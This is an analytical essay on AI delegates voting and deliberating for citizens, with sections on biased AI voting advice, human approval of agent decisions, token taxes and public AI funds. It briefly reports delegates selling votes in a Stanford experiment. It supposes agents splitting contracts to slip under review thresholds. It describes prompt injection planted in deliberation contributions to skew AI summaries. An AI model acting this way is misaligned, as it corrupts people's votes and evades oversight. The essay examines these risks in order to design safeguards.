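*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents take part in discussions while their owners are away. An agent interviews its owner, keeps notes on her views and periodically looks for discussions it has enough information to join. It writes an opinion for her and ranks possible joint statements, and the site uses all the rankings to pick a winner. At the time of the report, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

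Agents' opinions resembled one another more when the agents wrote from their notes than when they first interviewed their owners about the topic. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity was 0.75 for opinions written from notes and 0.65 for those written after topic interviews, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes were no more distinctive.

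Owners can edit anything their agents submit, and the site emails them each week about the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. Only eight of the 91 people who had submitted opinions through the site's own agents had revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but it seems more likely that many never looked. Corrections also change only what an agent does in future, so an owner who finds a mistake has to look for similar ones herself, which is more work if her agent has been busy.

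None of these votes were binding. Shareholder meetings may be the first place where AI helps cast large numbers of binding votes. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that JPMorgan is building an AI system to vote on behalf of clients with $7 trillion in assets, presumably with people still involved. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes going further, with models that vote according to each shareholder's preferences.

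### Why the direction of errors matters

The harm from inaccurate delegates would depend on whether their errors cancel out. Suppose a million people vote on a yes-or-no question, and 600,000 of them use the same assistant, which miscasts 2% of their ballots, or 12,000. Each miscast ballot moves the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If every error favours the same side, the margin moves by 24,000 votes. If the errors are independent and equally likely to favour either side, the typical shift is 2 × √12,000, or about 220 votes.

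The table shows how this would affect the vote on a proposal that should pass by 510,000 to 490,000, assuming the assistant's users are divided the same way as everyone else.

| The assistant's errors | Ballots miscast | Margin in favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2%, at random | 12,000 | About 19,500, give or take 220 |
| 30%, at random | 180,000 | About 12,800, give or take 710 |
| 2%, all against the proposal | 12,000 | −4,000, so it fails |

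Random errors shrink the lead slightly because the larger side has more ballots to lose, but they hardly ever reverse the result. An assistant that got 30% of ballots wrong at random would misrepresent 180,000 people, yet the side with more support would still win. An assistant that was 98% accurate could make the wrong side win if its errors favored that side. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether an election is safe.

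Real errors do tend in one direction. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on tax, immigration and climate change, and the importance they gave each issue. They compared the party it recommended with the one chosen by a standard formula. For each party, the formula multiplies the distance between the voter's position and the party's position, as supplied by experts, by the importance of the issue, then adds up the results across issues. It picks the party with the lowest total.

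Gemini recommended the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters. But it recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% to 20% under the formula, and the left-wing party Die Linke to 2% instead of 5%. If 600,000 of a million voters followed advice like this, the AfD would get 54,000 to 60,000 more votes than if they had followed the formula. The formula is an imperfect guide to how anybody should vote because it ignores all other issues and whether a party is competent. But both methods had the same information about the voters, so the difference came from the model. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish why, but the AfD may appear more often in the text Gemini was trained on.

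A model's sources can have the same effect. According to Free Systems, AI models in Japan recommended the Communist Party to left-wing voters, apparently because they could access that party's website but very little from established newspapers or other parties. Everyone who relied on those models would get advice based on the same limited sources.

Having several providers reduces the danger if their errors are independent. Suppose five companies each serve 120,000 of the 600,000 users, and each company's 2% of errors all lean in one direction, chosen at random. Each company moves the margin by 4,800 votes, and the typical combined shift is 4,800 × √5, or about 10,700, less than half of the original 24,000. But models are trained on much the same text, so the five companies' errors may not be independent. On Low and colleagues' site, agents that people ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider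 range of models, produced opinions just as similar as those of the site's own agents. The four models that Fulay and colleagues tested came from two companies, and their defaults on disputed policies tended to be liberal.

Election officials could test directly whether delegates share a lean. They could ask 1,000 randomly chosen users to answer a practice question themselves, then compare each user's answer with their delegate's. A 2% error rate would produce about 20 disagreements. If users were evenly divided on the question and the errors were random, all 20 would favour the same side in only about one in 500,000 tests. Officials would need to repeat the test after every software update.

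### Whether people form opinions by taking part

Even a faithful and unbiased delegate faces the objection that citizens don't have a finished set of preferences for it to discover. Schneier on Security's *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a critical review of Schneier and Sanders's book, argues that people form preferences through governing. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* adds that even if an AI could identify citizens' judgements, nothing would ensure that citizens had reached those judgements through informed debate. For example, a woman might support a bus lane until she hears a wheelchair user describe losing the only parking space near the clinic. Her delegate could not have learned what she heard from her past votes.

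Schneier and Sanders warn that people who leave politics to their AI proxies could forget how to do it, and that people who believe a proxy's account of their preferences could lose any convictions of their own. Some of the Stanford students experienced a mild version of this. One student's agent stated a principle that the student had never put into words but recognised as right. On other issues, students felt they were letting the AI do the thinking.

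A fidelity score, like the test for decisiveness, doesn't show whether a delegate learned its owner's views or changed them, so testers should record the owner's views before the owner hears from the delegate.

The evidence that AI can change political views is fairly strong. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review experiments in which AI-written messages shifted policy attitudes as effectively as messages written by people, and conversations with AI changed voters' preferences. Chatbots that agreed with people also made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, and people saw those chatbots as unbiased. Evidence that delegation erodes civic skill is thinner. Enríquez and colleagues say only that citizens who outsource their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and become worse at reasoning for themselves. Testing this would probably take years of observation.

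The main defense of AI delegates is that few people have time to study every question themselves. If a city put 300 questions a year to its residents and each took 20 minutes to understand, a resident would need 100 hours to understand them all. Most people already hand nearly all such decisions to a party, often without knowing its policies well. On the three issues in Atkinson and Saproza's survey, just over half of the German voters would have been closer to the party Gemini recommended than to the one they chose, while about 12% would have been further away. The predicted benefit was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most.

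Sorota, by contrast, argues in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* that a "paradigm of deference", in which citizens vote every few years and leave the rest to officials, has prepared people to let AI decide for them as well.

Delegates seem better than parties at following a person's mix of opinions, since someone who wants lower taxes and stricter pollution rules may find no party that offers both. But parties argue in public, and voters can punish them for the results. If a million private delegates passed a disastrous budget, there would be nobody to vote out. Delegating votes to other people has also worked poorly in experiments cited by Enríquez and colleagues. Groups that could delegate did worse than groups in which everybody voted or people could abstain, and participants had trouble judging who deserved their vote. These results may not carry over to AI delegates, which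 try to follow their owners' views rather than supply expertise, but owners would still have to judge whether their delegates were any good.

### AI-assisted deliberation

Enríquez and colleagues would rather use AI to help people deliberate than have it deliberate for them. Citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public studies an issue and makes recommendations, typically have only 50 to 200 members because they need venues, payments and trained facilitators. AI can do some of the work of running them, such as translating, summarising thousands of comments and suggesting politer wording, while people still reach the conclusions.

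The evidence for parts of this approach is encouraging. In one experiment, an AI that suggested rephrasings improved conversations between political opponents without shifting their views on policy. In another, people became less extreme after an AI asked them to explain the arguments for their position and offered no information of its own. Low and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine, which drafts a joint statement from participants' opinions and revises it after their criticisms. In a large British study, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

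An AI that summarises a debate can still distort it. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that AI summaries underrepresent minority views and depend on the order in which comments appear. Participants could also attack the system by putting instructions for the summarising model in their contributions. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such contributions to a British deliberation, with instructions that could amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect the consensus.

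The bigger limitation of assisted deliberation is that people still have to read, write and come back, which is why Low and colleagues turned to delegates. A city could reasonably use assisted deliberation for the few decisions that matter most and delegates for some of the rest.

### Conditions for letting delegates vote

Delegates that decide without asking would need stricter rules than those that only inform, including a duty of loyalty like the one a lawyer owes a client. Free Systems gives the example of a citizen who asks her agent to file a complaint against the company that built its model. She needs to know that the agent will file it, even though the company can alter the agent at any time. Free Systems calls for something close to a fiduciary duty, with technical safeguards that would reveal a breach. Such a duty matters more here than for platform-owned shopping agents, because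 people can at least return a bad purchase.

A delegate's loyalty should include secrecy, because its notes record how its owner would vote. An employer or an abusive husband could demand to see the notes, and a vote buyer could use them to check that a seller had kept a bargain. Lavi suggests that people care less about political privacy than they used to and might not need it once power is widely shared, but that seems too optimistic given these risks.

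Citizens should also be able to switch delegates easily. Gudiño-Rosero argues that competition between model providers reduces the risk of manipulation and capture, but this works only if a person can take her delegate's notes with her. Even then, switching doesn't protect her from a bias she can't see, so officials would need to publish the results of tests for shared errors.

For important votes, the owner should approve her delegate's vote beforehand, since so few people correct their agents afterwards. The delegate shouldn't decide which votes are important, because it could classify a controversial one as routine. The law could list some subjects, such as constitutional changes, and each owner could add others. The delegation tokens that limit an agent's spending could also enforce this list. If the owner didn't reply to a request for approval, the safest default would be for the delegate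 to abstain. Turnout might then be low, but everyone who voted would have chosen to.

Finally, nobody should be able to buy influence over delegates. A ban would have to cover developers who accept money to favour a candidate, owners who rent out their delegates, and delegates that sell votes, as some did in the Stanford legislature. Stopping campaigns from writing material designed to sway AI readers would be much harder, because such material is difficult to distinguish from ordinary political argument. In an experiment that Free Systems describes, AI recommendations on shareholder votes closely matched those of professional advisers, but small changes to a proposal's wording could reverse them. A delegate could guard against this by reading several rewordings of each proposal, including one that reverses the question, and asking its owner whenever its answers are inconsistent.

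## Decisions and income reserved for people

Most defences against false votes, forged letters and disloyal delegates depend on someone counting accounts or checking agents correctly. Other safeguards would work even if nobody knew how many agents there were, because they reserve a particular decision or payment for people. For example, a law could allow only human judges to send someone to prison, or give every resident of a town an equal share of a public fund. The town would still need a reliable list of its residents to make the payments.

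### Which decisions to reserve

In a human-only ballot, voters mark the paper themselves in a booth and cannot delegate their vote. They can still take an agent's advice beforehand, so the rule protects only the act of voting. Human-only offices are already normal, since constitutions usually require officeholders to be citizens above a certain age. But a mayor who signs whatever her agents draft has no more control over the decisions than the human member of Bayern's company has over the software.

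Having a person make a decision is valuable mainly because that person can refuse. That suggests reserving for people the decisions where a refusal matters most, such as using force, imprisoning people, postponing an election, amending the constitution or giving AI systems new powers. The list should be short, because people may make some decisions less well than AI systems would. If an AI system judged asylum claims more accurately than people do, insisting on human judges would mean wrongly turning some refugees away.

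Citizens' assemblies chosen by lot are another way to reserve decisions for people. An operator with thousands of agents can't flood one, because officials draw the names and the members attend in person. Ireland's assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended in 2017 that the country relax its ban on abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but the government later dropped or weakened many of them. An assembly is harder to ignore if the law sends its proposals straight to a referendum.

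Assemblies are also poor at settling close questions. In an assembly of 99, a view held by 48% of the public will have a majority about a third of the time, while a view held by 30% will almost never have one.

### When human approval is empty

Suppose a welfare office's AI agents make 10,000 decisions a day, and the law requires a human official to approve each one. A single official working eight hours without a break would have 2.88 seconds per decision, which is long enough to read a name and an amount but not to check whether the amount is right. If a proper check takes five minutes, one official can do 96 a day, and the office would need 105 officials to check every decision.

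Besides enough time, the official needs information that didn't come from the agent and the freedom to refuse a decision without harming her career. The office could test her review by adding 50 deliberately wrong decisions to the ones she is asked to approve. If she rejects 2% of the planted errors and 2% of everything else, she isn't distinguishing wrong decisions from the rest, and her approval only gives the office someone to blame for mistakes.

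European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. Under regulators' guidance, token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. An approval that took an official 2.88 seconds would presumably count as token, but a claimant would first have to find out how little time the official had spent.

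### Checking fewer decisions properly

The official could check 96 randomly chosen decisions a day. If 2% of all decisions are wrong, she has an 86% chance of finding at least one error in a day and is almost certain to find one within a week. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect a fault that affects many cases, but not to prevent rare disasters. If one decision a day is catastrophic, she has about a 1 in 104 chance of catching it.

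With a threshold, only the largest decisions would go to her. But an agent trained to avoid delays might split a £100,000 contract into 11 contracts of about £9,091 to stay under a £10,000 limit. The office could add up each supplier's contracts, but it would have to know which suppliers were really the same. Small decisions can also add up. Cutting 9,904 people's income by £20 a week each would take away more than £10 million a year without any single decision crossing a limit.

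Delaying decisions lets the people affected do some of the checking. If each decision took effect after 30 days and 1% of claimants objected, the official would receive 100 objections a day, slightly more than she can handle. But 300,000 decisions would be pending at any time, and some people waiting for rent money would lose their homes. Agents also make objecting easy, so more claimants might object. If 10% did, the backlog would grow by 904 cases a day.

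For many decisions, it is better to act immediately and keep the power to reverse the decision later. This works for a payment but not for a demolition, and the reversal can be slow. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income. It ran for several years before the government conceded in 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The government later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars.

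Reversing a whole system also requires people who can do the work without it. If the welfare office has dismissed its caseworkers, switching off the agents would stop everyone's benefits. Having people decide one case in every hundred would cost more, but it would keep some staff practised at the work.

### Agents that follow a community's norms

People would still never review most decisions, so a lot depends on how agents behave when nobody is checking. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and her co-authors argue that instructions can't fully specify how agents should behave, because whoever gives them can't foresee every situation. They want agents that can work out what a community accepts and adjust to it, as a new employee does.

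Suppose an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer, and a local politician asks it to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. The retailer's instructions cover only price, quality and reliability. A human buyer would probably refuse, knowing that giving in was improper and that other firms might shun the retailer for it. Hadfield and her co-authors think democracy depends on many small refusals like this, which would disappear if compliant agents replaced the people who make them.

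The proposal separates competence, the ability to predict which acts the community will punish, from compliance, which means avoiding those acts even when nobody would notice. An agent that is competent but not compliant might pay a bribe that was likely to stay secret. Compliance could be measured by how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed the norms perfectly.

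Agents would also need somewhere to take hard cases. Hadfield and her co-authors suggest institutions in which citizens' assemblies, juries or expert panels write standards and judge examples. An agent could send a question while it worked and get back a jury's ruling or a prediction of one. Juries would regularly decide real cases to keep the predictions accurate. Agents would also help enforce the norms, for example by refusing to trade with a firm that ignored court orders.

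Having agents follow norms is quite different from giving people a veto. Residents with a veto could block a new shopping centre just because they didn't want it, even if the developer's agents had broken no norm. Agents that follow norms can handle millions of decisions that nobody could review, but they mostly forecast people's judgement instead of asking for it.

Those forecasts could drift. Where agents do most of the trading, they will also do most of the shunning, so an agent that learns norms by watching others will learn mainly from other agents. The norms could then change even if no person changed their mind. Juries would prevent this only if they heard enough real cases and agents gave more weight to their rulings than to one another's behaviour. The proposal is still a research agenda, so nobody knows how well this would work.

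### Taxing tokens

Rules that reserve decisions for people don't provide them with an income. If automation reduces wages, people will have less influence through spending, and governments will lose revenue. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), about three quarters of American federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

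Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from public finance to show the limits of taxing work. The most a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP, is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)),

where *α* is the share of income that goes to capital and *ε* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, raising *α* from 40% to 90% cuts the maximum from about 46% of GDP to less than 10%.

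One proposal is to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. At a rate of 10%, an AI company that charges $1 for tokens would pay the government 10 cents. Only companies above a certain revenue would owe the tax. It would apply only to final use, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. The money would go to the country where the customer is, even if the model runs elsewhere, which would help countries that have no AI companies.

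The cloud company whose computers run the model would check the number of tokens and report the tax due. It would first try to verify the count without seeing how the model works. If that failed, it would charge a standard amount for that type of model, an idea borrowed from Norway's oil taxes. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generated its output. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only these inspections would work today.

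An AI company could underpay the tax by dividing the same text into fewer tokens, reporting a cheaper model than it used, or leaving out the hidden tokens that models produce while reasoning. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers is even harder to tax, because no cloud company can report its usage. The suggested remedy is an international register of advanced chips, with monitoring built into the hardware.

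Some of this machinery may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, tax officials can audit the bill, as they do for other sales taxes. An op-ed in The American Prospect points out that AI companies already track usage to charge their largest customers. Counting tokens matters more when a company doesn't charge separately for its AI, as with a free search engine.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing computing because a company that produced the same answer with half the computing would pay half as much computing tax. But a percentage tax has much the same weakness, because competition would probably lower the price of tokens as computing costs fell. Other units can be worse, such as the 10-kilobyte units of "computational processing" that a Senate bill criticised by Leahey (2026) would tax. By that measure, a five-megabyte holiday photo is 500 units and a 1,700-word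 legal opinion is about one.

The exemption for businesses is a bigger problem. In the dishwasher example, the woman would pay tax on her agent's tokens, but the repair firm would pay none on its agent's. A company that replaced 1,000 clerks with agents would be exempt too, so the tax would do little to discourage automation or raise money from trade between agents.

A bill in the House of Representatives would instead tax AI to fund jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure and care. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was more, and the rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*. A company that used a freely available model to cut its workforce costs would pay the tax itself, according to the office of Representative Greg Casar (2026) in *Casar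 Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*.

Token taxes would protect citizens' influence only indirectly. Irwin and colleagues fear that governments living on AI revenue would neglect their people, as some oil states do, and want the tax in place before governments lose the incentive to share with them. But a token tax is itself AI revenue that a government could live on. Taxing final use gives the government some reason to care whether people can afford AI services, though a few rich customers could supply as much revenue as many poor ones.

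Ramzanali also argues for taxing AI on the grounds that governments have long used taxes to check concentrations of economic and political power. A company that pays more tax has less to spend on lobbying, though at rates of 2% or 3% the difference would be small.

### Public funds, dividends and shares

A public fund could give people a share of AI profits and some control over how companies invest. Some existing funds provide only one of these.

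Alaska's Permanent Fund saves part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents an equal yearly dividend, but trustees decide how to invest the money. The returns on Norway's much larger fund help pay for public services rather than individual dividends. Norway's parliament has approved ethical guidelines that led the fund to sell its shares in tobacco companies, so voters have some say over how it invests. But the fund holds small stakes in thousands of foreign companies, so it has little influence over most of them.

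Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far more ambitious fund in June 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require every company with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue to issue enough new shares to give the public half of its equity. A company with 100 shares, for instance, would issue another 100. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and choose as many directors as that stake allowed. Those directors could lawfully put goals such as public safety and workers' welfare above profit.

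Half the votes would be enough to block most proposals but not to pass one that every other shareholder opposed. Voters would have only indirect influence over the commission, because the president would appoint its members from lists drawn up by congressional leaders. No more than four could belong to one party, and the commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. Even so, anyone who gained control of four commissioners would have great power over the whole industry.

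The payments are less certain than the votes. Congress could spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. If the fund held $1 trillion of shares, the most it could pay would be about $150 per American a year. But the fund could not be required to sell shares to cover a payout, so it might have little cash unless the companies paid dividends. Congress would also decide how to divide the money between direct payments and services.

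AI companies have also proposed public funds. OpenAI's would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* that Sam Altman suggested 5% of leading companies' equity. A 5% stake would bring in money but carry very few shareholder votes.

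It could also make governments reluctant to regulate. If the public owned 5% of companies worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that lowered their value by a tenth would cost the fund $5 billion. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking, among other things, insurance against regulation. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of public stakes overlook the "civic dividends".

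Giving shares directly to citizens would avoid putting a few officials in charge, but small shareholders often don't vote. If citizens owned half of a company and one in ten of them voted, they would cast 5% of the possible votes, and a founder with 20% would outvote them four to one. AI delegates could raise turnout, if they voted as the citizens wanted. People who needed cash might sell their shares, as many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers cheaply in the early 1990s. A ban on sales would protect their votes but stop them from using the shares to raise money in an emergency.

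| Arrangement | Money for people | Say over investment |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Depends on how the government spends it | None |
| Alaska's fund | A yearly payment | None directly |
| Norway's fund | Public services | Through parliament, mostly over small stakes |
| Sanders's bill | Whatever Congress approves, up to about 5% of the fund a year | Seven appointees vote half the shares |
| Shares for every citizen | Dividends, or the sale price | One vote per share, until they sell |

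### Who would keep these rules in force

A rule needs someone with the power and the motive to keep it. If people lost their leverage, a government could cancel their dividends, dissolve their assemblies and replace human judges. Leicht argues that giving everyone a share of computing power wouldn't solve this, because others could take it from people who had no other leverage. He also doesn't think people living on welfare would have power as consumers, since whoever paid for the welfare could keep the money and spend it themselves.

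Alaska's experience suggests that public support gives a fund only limited protection. In 1999 about 83% of voters rejected a plan to use some of the fund's earnings for government spending. But when oil revenue fell, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that dividends depend on the legislature's yearly approval. Sanders's bill lists payments of $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund's capital has been safer because the state constitution protects it.

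Norway's fund is established by ordinary law, and a broad agreement among political parties has limited how much governments spend from it. This fits the view that institutions can last through habit and shared values. But neither fund has been tested in a place that could do without its people.

Constitutional protection can make a rule last longer. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary law with a 5% chance of repeal each year has about a 21% chance of surviving for 30 years. If a constitution reduces the yearly risk to 1%, the chance of survival rises to about 74%, assuming that courts enforce the constitution and officials obey the courts. Rules are easier to enforce when breaches are easy to see. A court can check whether every resident received a payment far more easily than whether humans have "meaningful control". Constitutional protection also preserves mistakes, so it would be risky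 for a detailed tax on a technology that changes every few months.

Dividing control between several bodies would make a safeguard harder to remove. Suppose a legislature, a court and a citizens' assembly would all have to agree to abolish it, and each has a 20% chance of agreeing in a crisis. If they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.8%. If all three rely on the same AI system for advice, that chance could be close to 20%. Requiring agreement can also block a useful reform.

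Reserving some jobs for people might protect the other safeguards better than any legal wording could. If police officers, soldiers, judges and tax officials had to be human, a government that wanted to end elections would still need many people's cooperation. These officials would keep some leverage, provided they could refuse orders and machines couldn't quickly replace them. But they might not use it for everyone else's benefit, since armies have often helped overthrow democracies.

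There is a good case for acting while people still have leverage, as the striking dockworkers did. But Irwin and colleagues suggest waiting until AI profits reach transformative levels before applying a token tax, to avoid discouraging innovation. Governments could do both by passing a tax now that takes effect automatically later. However, the companies due to pay it would have years to grow richer and lobby for repeal. A small tax that starts immediately and pays people a visible dividend would give voters something to defend.

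Competition between countries makes it harder to reserve decisions and income for people. If human checks reduced a country's growth from 4% a year to 3%, a rival that started at the same size and had no such checks would have an economy 21% larger after 20 years. In war, a delay of seconds could matter more than the lost growth. Countries that tax AI may also face retaliation. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and suggest that groups of countries act together. The European Union was able to pass its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition partly because companies want access to its market.

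Rivals can sometimes agree to reserve a decision for people. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to check compliance, and checking would be difficult. Inspectors can count missiles or large data centres, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the officer who approves a launch has time to say no.
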